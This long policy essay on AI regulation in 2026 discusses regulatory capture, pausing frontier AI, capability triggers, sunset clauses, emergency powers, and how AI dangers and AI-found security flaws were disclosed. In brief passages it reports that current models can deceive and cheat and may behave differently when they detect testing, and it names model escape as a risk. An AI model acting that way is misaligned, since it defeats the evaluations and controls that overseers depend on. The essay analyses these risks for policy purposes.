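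Fixed costs do favour large companies. A $10 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Legislators usually address this by exempting smaller companies, as California and New York do with their revenue thresholds. Because Amodei's principles concern frontier models, a similar threshold in the federal law would answer much of Sacks's objection, though perhaps not all of it. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute the claim that such exemptions spare them. VandeHei and Allen report the opposite objection from AI safety advocates, who have long warned that small models can be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

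A company can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its main rival was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises Anthropic's draft for letting the evaluators who check AI models certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected these evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audits at the lowest price.

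Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules so burdensome that only very large companies can comply, while Hashim thinks the rules it proposed would barely restrain such a company. These accusations are hard to reconcile, but both could be partly right, because a law can burden small firms with paperwork and still leave regulators unable to stop a large one. Self-interest is a good reason to read Anthropic's proposals closely, but it doesn't show that any particular proposal is bad. Independent testing, for example, would be no more or less useful if a university had suggested it.

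### Pacing, pausing and restraint

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace automated AI research. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more signed later. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They argue that any company or country that slows down alone will fall behind, and that nobody yet has a way to slow everyone at once.

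The request is modest because building a brake does not commit anyone to using it. That makes it the kind of early step Collingridge recommended, cheap and easy to abandon. It also meant that people with different aims could sign the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped laboratories would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. The short statement does not say who would decide to apply the brake, or on what evidence.

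Amodei's speed limit is a more specific version of the same idea. VandeHei and Allen report that the wait would last 60 to 90 days. Its effect would depend on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model would take 12 months to develop with the old model's help, and the new model doubles the pace. A company that uses the new model immediately finishes in six months. If it has to wait three months, it does three months' work at the old pace, then the remaining nine months' work in four and a half months, so it finishes after seven and a half months.

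Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the next model by only about a week. But if the new model made research ten times as fast, a three-month wait would lengthen the work from 1.2 months to 3.9. The limit would therefore slow companies most during the kind of runaway acceleration that Amodei fears, and only slightly while AI contributes little to research.

People who want an immediate pause think such limits are far too weak. They argue that the first uncontrollable system might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, and that no one knows how capable a system has to be before that happens. A government that waits for clear evidence could therefore wait too long. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus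 that people could build it safely. This would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring developers to show that the technology is safe before anyone built it.

VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares doing that research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. This is a good argument against the 2023 letter, but it makes a pause look more useful now than in 2023.

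Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His view of what is feasible is slightly at odds with the rest of his plan, which relies on export controls and blocks on remote access to data centres to hold China back. If those controls work well, they would also make it easier to pause without losing the lead, but if they don't, slowing down American companies is risky too.

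Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues for restraint. In January 2026 he complained that legislators were adopting rules with almost no evidence that they would work. Bills in Utah and Washington, for example, would make companion chatbots remind users that they are talking to software, in some cases every hour. People may learn to ignore these reminders, and then miss an important one. Many state laws provide too little money or data to find out whether their rules work.

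He wants governments to leave most "Boring AI" alone and intervene only against proven risks at the frontier. Part of his case has since weakened, because Mythos Preview and the attacks by OpenAI's agents provided the kind of proof he asked for, at least for hacking. His complaint about chatbot reminders is unaffected. It is also a warning to people who want to start with present harms, because lawmakers can have good evidence of a harm and still be guessing at the remedy.

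### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show what the choice between early and late rules depends on. The numbers here are invented and could stand for billions of dollars.

Suppose an early rule causes a loss of 2, and a shock, such as a major attack by AI agents, has probability *p*. If the government has waited, the shock causes a loss of 15, with 5 from direct harm and 10 from the hasty rule that follows. If the government already has a well-aimed rule, the shock still does 5 in direct harm, but no hasty rule follows. The expected loss is 2 + 5*p* from acting early and 15*p* from waiting, so acting early is better when *p* is above 0.2.

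Suppose the early rule may also be badly aimed, with probability *m*, and that a badly aimed rule saves nothing. The government then pays 2 for it and still loses 15 after a shock. The rule saves 10 only if there is a shock and the rule was well aimed, which has probability *p*(1 − *m*). Acting early is better when 10*p*(1 − *m*) is above 2, so the threshold for *p* rises to 0.2/(1 − *m*).

| Chance that the early rule is badly aimed | Acting early is better if the chance of a shock is above |
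|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 80% or more | Never |

A legislature that is poor at predicting dangers should therefore wait even if it thinks a shock is quite likely. The harm done by the hasty rule matters just as much. If that harm were 3 instead of 10, a perfectly aimed early rule would be worthwhile only if the chance of a shock were above 67%. People who think panicked laws do enormous damage therefore have the most reason to legislate early, though many of them advise waiting.

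Waiting can also lead to a better-targeted rule. Suppose the chance of a shock is 50% overall, and a year of research would cut the chance of a badly targeted rule from 50% to 20%. Acting now has an expected loss of 7. Waiting a year has an expected loss of 6.1 if the chance of a shock in that year is 10%, but 7.3 if it is 30%, and the two choices are equal at 25%. The value of waiting therefore depends on how quickly research improves the rule and how soon a shock is likely.

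The example leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the real value of *p*. A hasty rule may turn out to be worth having, as much of the American drug law of 1962 did. A good early rule might prevent both some of the harm and the hasty rule, while a bad one might do harm by making people feel safe. The losses also fall on different people, because companies pay for an early rule and the public suffers most of the shock. Above all, the arithmetic does not fit extinction, because society could not absorb that harm as it could a 5, and no legislature would remain to overreact.

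### Triggers

Lawmakers can use a trigger to try to avoid choosing between acting early and waiting for evidence. They decide on the rule early, while they are calm, but it places little burden on companies until that evidence appears.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and offered it a year later as a prototype for regulation. The policy defines capability thresholds, such as the ability to give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic says it tests its models regularly, and that a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards and better protection against theft. Models below the thresholds face no further delay. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a similar system for the whole industry, in which laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before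 crossing the next threshold of intelligence.

The weak point of rules triggered by a model's capabilities is the test for those capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. A company short of money might instead decide that an unclear result means the threshold has not been reached. A model may also perform differently when it can tell it is being tested. And a trigger covers only the dangers its designers thought of, so a model could become dangerous in some other way without setting it off.

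Writing the trigger into law would stop companies from changing it when it became inconvenient. It would also make a badly chosen threshold harder to correct, which is the problem Amodei found with rigid lists. Legislators can still weaken the trigger at the last minute. The EU fixed the start date for its rules on high-risk AI two years in advance, then postponed them six days before most were due to apply.

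### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant for laws that might be mistakes, because legislators don't have to act to end them. Frazier wants AI laws to combine sunset clauses with requirements to collect data, so that legislators know whether a law worked when they decide whether to renew it.

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal rules proved too weak, the states could regulate again afterwards without needing Congress's permission. By contrast, Hashim objects that Anthropic's leaked draft would have displaced state laws such as SB 53 without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. Only a new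 act of Congress could then have made the rules stricter.

However, AI changes a lot in three years. Three years before that draft, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4. A clause that had to be renewed every year would keep up better, but companies would have to plan around rules that might soon lapse, and legislators would have to repeat the same argument each time.

Sunset clauses have failed before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in early 2006. By that time agencies were used to the powers, and few politicians wanted the blame if another attack followed. A frightened legislature could treat an emergency AI law the same way.

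In 1994 the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. Researchers working for the Justice Department had concluded that it was too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime, partly because people could keep the weapons and magazines they already owned. The ban expired because there weren't enough votes to renew it, not because anyone had shown that it didn't work. An expiry date makes legislators decide whether to keep a law, but they need good data to decide sensibly.

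### Emergency powers

Triggers and sunset clauses do not help an official who learns that a model already on sale may be dangerous. The order against Fable 5 showed what can happen when that official has no suitable power. A better emergency power would include a fast appeal and published criteria, so that companies know in advance what would justify an order.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the Commerce Department block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have had to persuade a federal court first, and no other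 agency could have suspended a model.

This design would have prevented a repeat of the June order, but it might also have prevented justified orders. Hashim points out that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noticed that the court would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but not how leaving it on sale might harm the public. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. In his November plan, Amodei asks instead for a "well-defined administrative process", which suggests an agency would make the decision.

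Aviation law falls between these extremes. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The holder then has two days to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to rule that there is no emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. If the same timetable had applied to Fable 5, Anthropic could have had a first ruling by 19 June. Instead, the public regained access on 1 July, after private negotiations.

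Even a well-designed legal power does little good if officials are reluctant to use it. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 Max crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing total deaths to 346, and the FAA grounded the planes three days later, after China and the European Union had done so. Grounding a popular aircraft costs airlines money immediately, while regulators can only estimate how many crashes it will prevent. An agency asked to switch off an AI model that millions of people use for their work would face the same pressure.

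## How should an AI danger be announced?

Anyone who finds a dangerous AI model, or a weakness that AI has exposed, has to decide what to tell the public. Saying too little leaves people unable to protect themselves, while saying too much can help attackers or frighten people who can do nothing about the danger. Research on disasters, epidemics and food scares offers fairly clear advice, but three announcements about AI and computer security in 2026 show how hard it can be to follow.

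### What crisis researchers recommend

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote a manual on how officials should talk to the public in an emergency. Much of the advice in this field is to speak early, admit what is uncertain, give people something to do and not promise more safety than the evidence supports.

Speaking early helps partly because people judge organisations by whether they own up. In experiments by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, readers found a company more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when they heard about it from somebody else.

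In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues tested whether admitting doubt reduces public trust, as officials often fear. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with almost 5,800 people in total. People trusted a figure only slightly less when it came with a numerical range. Vague wording, such as a remark that the true number might be higher or lower, reduced trust more.

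Frightening messages generally change people's attitudes and behaviour, and they work better when they also tell people how to protect themselves, according to a 2015 analysis of 127 papers by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues. The researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired, which is evidence against the idea that alarm about AI must paralyse people. But many of the messages were about personal health risks, which people can reduce by getting vaccinated or giving up cigarettes, and individuals can't take a similar precaution against extinction.

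False alarms can also do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where forecasters had issued more false alarms. An AI warning that gives no date or place can't be proved wrong as clearly as a tornado warning, but people may still tire of hearing it.

### Britain's reassurance about beef

British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. In February 1989 a group of scientists advising the government judged that the risk to people was remote, but warned that if they were wrong the implications would be "extremely serious". Ministers and officials repeated the judgement for years and mostly left out the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

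On 20 March 1996 the British government told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new brain disease in ten young people. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. The brain disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed what it said. The inquiry found that the government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and called its campaign of reassurance a mistake. The public felt betrayed in 1996 and had less trust in later official statements about risk. The reassurance also weakened the government's 1989 ban on the most dangerous parts of cattle in human food, because the people enforcing it did not know how much might depend on it.

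The officials were roughly right about the size of the risk to any one person, since 178 deaths is about one for every 330,000 people in Britain. Their mistake was to present a provisional opinion as settled fact. They could have said that beef was probably safe, that scientists were not sure, and that anyone who wanted to be careful could avoid certain products.

### Three disclosures compared

Unlike a flood warning, a warning about a software flaw can make the danger worse by helping attackers. Security researchers therefore usually tell the people who can repair a flaw first, and the public once a repair is ready. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is in tension with the advice to speak early. That tension arose in all three announcements of 2026.

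| | Mythos Preview, April | PHP flaws, October | Cryptography, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told first | More than 50 organisations and US officials | PHP's developers | The US government, then Britain and some technology companies |
| Withheld | The model, and details of unrepaired flaws | The flaws, until a repair was ready | The affected algorithms, the methods and the dates of discovery |
| What the public could do | Install updates | Website owners could install the new version | Organisations could replace old encryption; most people could do little |
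| What followed | Repairs, then wider access | A leak, shutdowns and few confirmed break-ins | Guesswork, a fall in Bitcoin and faster plans to switch |

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Over 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access, and some partners had been using the model for weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

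Anthropic withheld the model but published a 244-page document on its abilities and safety, the company's first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

The company also made claims about flaws it could not yet describe. It published a hash of the details, which is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code. Outsiders have to wait for Anthropic to release the text, but anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that the company wrote exactly this in April and has not changed it since.

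Outsiders partly confirmed Anthropic's claims. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice.

This was the most orderly of the three disclosures, because Anthropic controlled the model and could choose the date. Its main weakness is that a private company decided who could defend themselves first. All the named launch partners are American, and a hospital in another country had to rely on its suppliers being on the list. In October, Anthropic widened access by letting security professionals apply for one of three levels.

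### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. One of its developers saw the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024, but nobody knew a practical way to exploit it at the time. The security team could not agree on a fix, and work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

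On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over servers. OpenAI reported the same cause that day. PHP's developers made the repair their top priority and kept the danger secret for about ten weeks.

The secrecy failed two days before the planned release. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reference numbers for two flaws spread online on 20 October with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10 out of 10 instead of the correct 9.2. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its demonstration, and copies spread even though it deleted the original. The foundation brought the release forward by only one day, to 21 October, because the organisations that distribute PHP were still preparing the fix for their users.

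For about a day, website owners knew that something was badly wrong but had no official fix to install. Many took their sites offline. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access. Once the new version was out, the instructions were simple, and WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) urged site owners to act immediately.

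People in the industry disagree about whether the secret was still worth keeping by then. The software company Chainguard gave its customers the fix early, and its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports do not hold up. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempted attacks from 17 October, four days before the release, which would mean the attackers did not need the leak.

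*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the expected wave of hacked websites had been largely averted by the end of October. Irei asks whether the episode was an emergency or hysteria. We cannot tell from the small number of break-ins, because a successful warning and a false alarm both end with little damage. A better test would compare sites that installed the patch quickly with similar sites that did not. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the patch was incomplete and that PHP had to release another in November.

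### The cryptography statement

The December announcement came out in stages over six days. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research on a theoretical weakness in post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found problems in some of the encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

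The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages. They are compatible because some information must stay secret for a long time. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Under a test proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some information is already at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to replace its encryption exceed the years until somebody can break that encryption. A file that must stay secret for ten years, on a system that takes one year to upgrade, is at risk if attackers can break the encryption in less than 11 years. A password that its owner changes every month is much safer. The agencies did not explain this clearly to the public.

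The timing caused a worse misunderstanding. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as following from Anthropic's research earlier that week. That research was about the new encryption the NSA wanted people to adopt, so a reader who connected the two might have delayed the switch. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on Thursday the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the discovery was new, valid and about other algorithms, but would not name them.

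Others tried to fill the gap, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of their reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, two of the most common families of encryption, were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought that some elliptic curves were probably weaker than believed and that RSA might be fine for now. The Financial Times later reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

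On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's research from Monday. Both companies will move their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

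The official guidance gave organisations plenty to do:

- The NSA told operators to list the encryption they use, replace it where they can and decide what to do with equipment that cannot be updated.
- The NCSC called for urgent action by organisations with sensitive data or critical systems. For most users, its chief executive advised better general security and a "measured approach" to the switch.

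Bitcoin owners had less information. The currency uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has approved a payment, and nobody had said whether those curves were safe. The price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Tsai quotes a report that four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to newer, more secure addresses on Thursday. The price rose about 3% around the time of Saturday's statement, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

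Some of the fall may have been a sensible response to a real danger, but the confusion was easier to avoid. If the companies had published their statement alongside the NSA's on Wednesday, people would have known at once that the new encryption was still recommended, and attackers would have learned nothing about the methods. Whether to name the algorithms is a harder choice, because naming them would have helped owners decide what to replace first but also shown attackers where to look.

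The companies' claim that there is no immediate threat resembles British ministers' reassurance that people could keep eating beef, and the public cannot check it either. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent. But the companies also admitted that the danger was serious enough to change their own plans, while the ministers made no such admission about beef.

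### A probability and nothing to do

Jacob Coxon's warning in September that AI could kill everyone was much more general. Neither his post nor Evan Hubinger's reply, with its estimate of more than 10%, told readers what they could do about the danger.

In a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon's post was vague and offered no proof. A friend who writes about the arts had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, and she found no answer in the post. Coxon did not name a project to stop, a law for Congress to pass or an executive who had ignored a warning. Forlini thinks he was more likely to cause anxiety than change.

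Her complaint fits the research on frightening messages and the poor results when researchers tested messages about extinction on voters. But some dangers leave individuals with nothing useful to do except ask their government to act, and people can work that out for themselves. In *‘Really scary’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), an art student in Toronto said the warning made her want AI regulation. Forlini's demand for documents is also hard on a former employee, who could be sued for publishing a company's internal messages.

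A general warning can still be more useful than Coxon's. A researcher could give a range, explain the basis for it, name an event that would raise or lower it, and support a particular measure. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did the last of these.

### Candour and softened language

Coxon's complaint that executives and senior researchers soften their words in public is also an answer to people who wanted him to sound calmer. If he is right, the milder words mislead the public about what the experts believe, even if every statement is true. An executive who says that AI "carries serious risks" could mean that the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a million. A legislator who hears only that phrase cannot tell which, and may spend far less time on the subject than it deserves.

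This would be worse than what happened with BSE, because British officials sincerely thought the risk they played down was remote. It would also be a form of elite panic.

Surveys are a better guide to what researchers believe than press releases or resignation letters. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5%. The survey is three years old, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, but it suggests Hubinger's estimate is high but not eccentric.

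Being candid about a belief does not show that it is true. Geoffrey Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable, but he said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told Vennavally-Rao that the number seemed to have been "thrown out for effect", though he still took Coxon's concerns seriously. A researcher can say that the estimate is sincere and that it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

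A warning about AI can be calm and still give a probability such as "one in ten". The best argument for milder language is that people stop listening to anyone who sounds extreme. That is a reason to use a calm tone, but not to leave out the number, because doing so changes what the listener learns.

### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

AI companies can profit from both alarm and calm. A model that is too dangerous to sell sounds very powerful, which may attract investors and customers, and fear may lead to rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. But companies also need customers to trust their products, and they may want to avoid lawsuits and strict laws. Security firms gain from alarm because they sell protection, and campaigners and journalists gain attention. Governments may prefer calm when they are worried about markets or have been slow to act.

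Sometimes the conflict of interest lies within one organisation. Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both food safety and the success of farming when it reassured people that beef was safe. Partly for this reason, the government set up a separate Food Standards Agency in 2000. AI companies are in a similar position, since they find dangers in the same models they sell.

An interested party can still be right, but its warning is weaker evidence if it would be likely to give the same warning when there was no danger. A warning deserves more weight when the person giving it would lose money by doing so. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real. A company that profits from alarm would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the reader's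 estimate only to about 27% (0.18 ÷ 0.66). Someone who would lose money by giving the warning would do so 50% of the time if the danger were real but only 5% of the time if it were not, so that person's warning should raise the estimate to about 71% (0.10 ÷ 0.14).

The December statement meets this standard fairly well. Two rivals made it together, both are paying to replace their own encryption, and a British agency said the discovery was valid. But the agency learned of the discovery from the US government, so its confirmation was not fully independent. The Rupture Brief also points to a lasting problem: knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

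Coxon's warning was costly too, because he gave up his job and his equity. This is good evidence that he meant it but weaker evidence that he was right, since a sincere person can misjudge a risk and he gave outsiders very little they could check.
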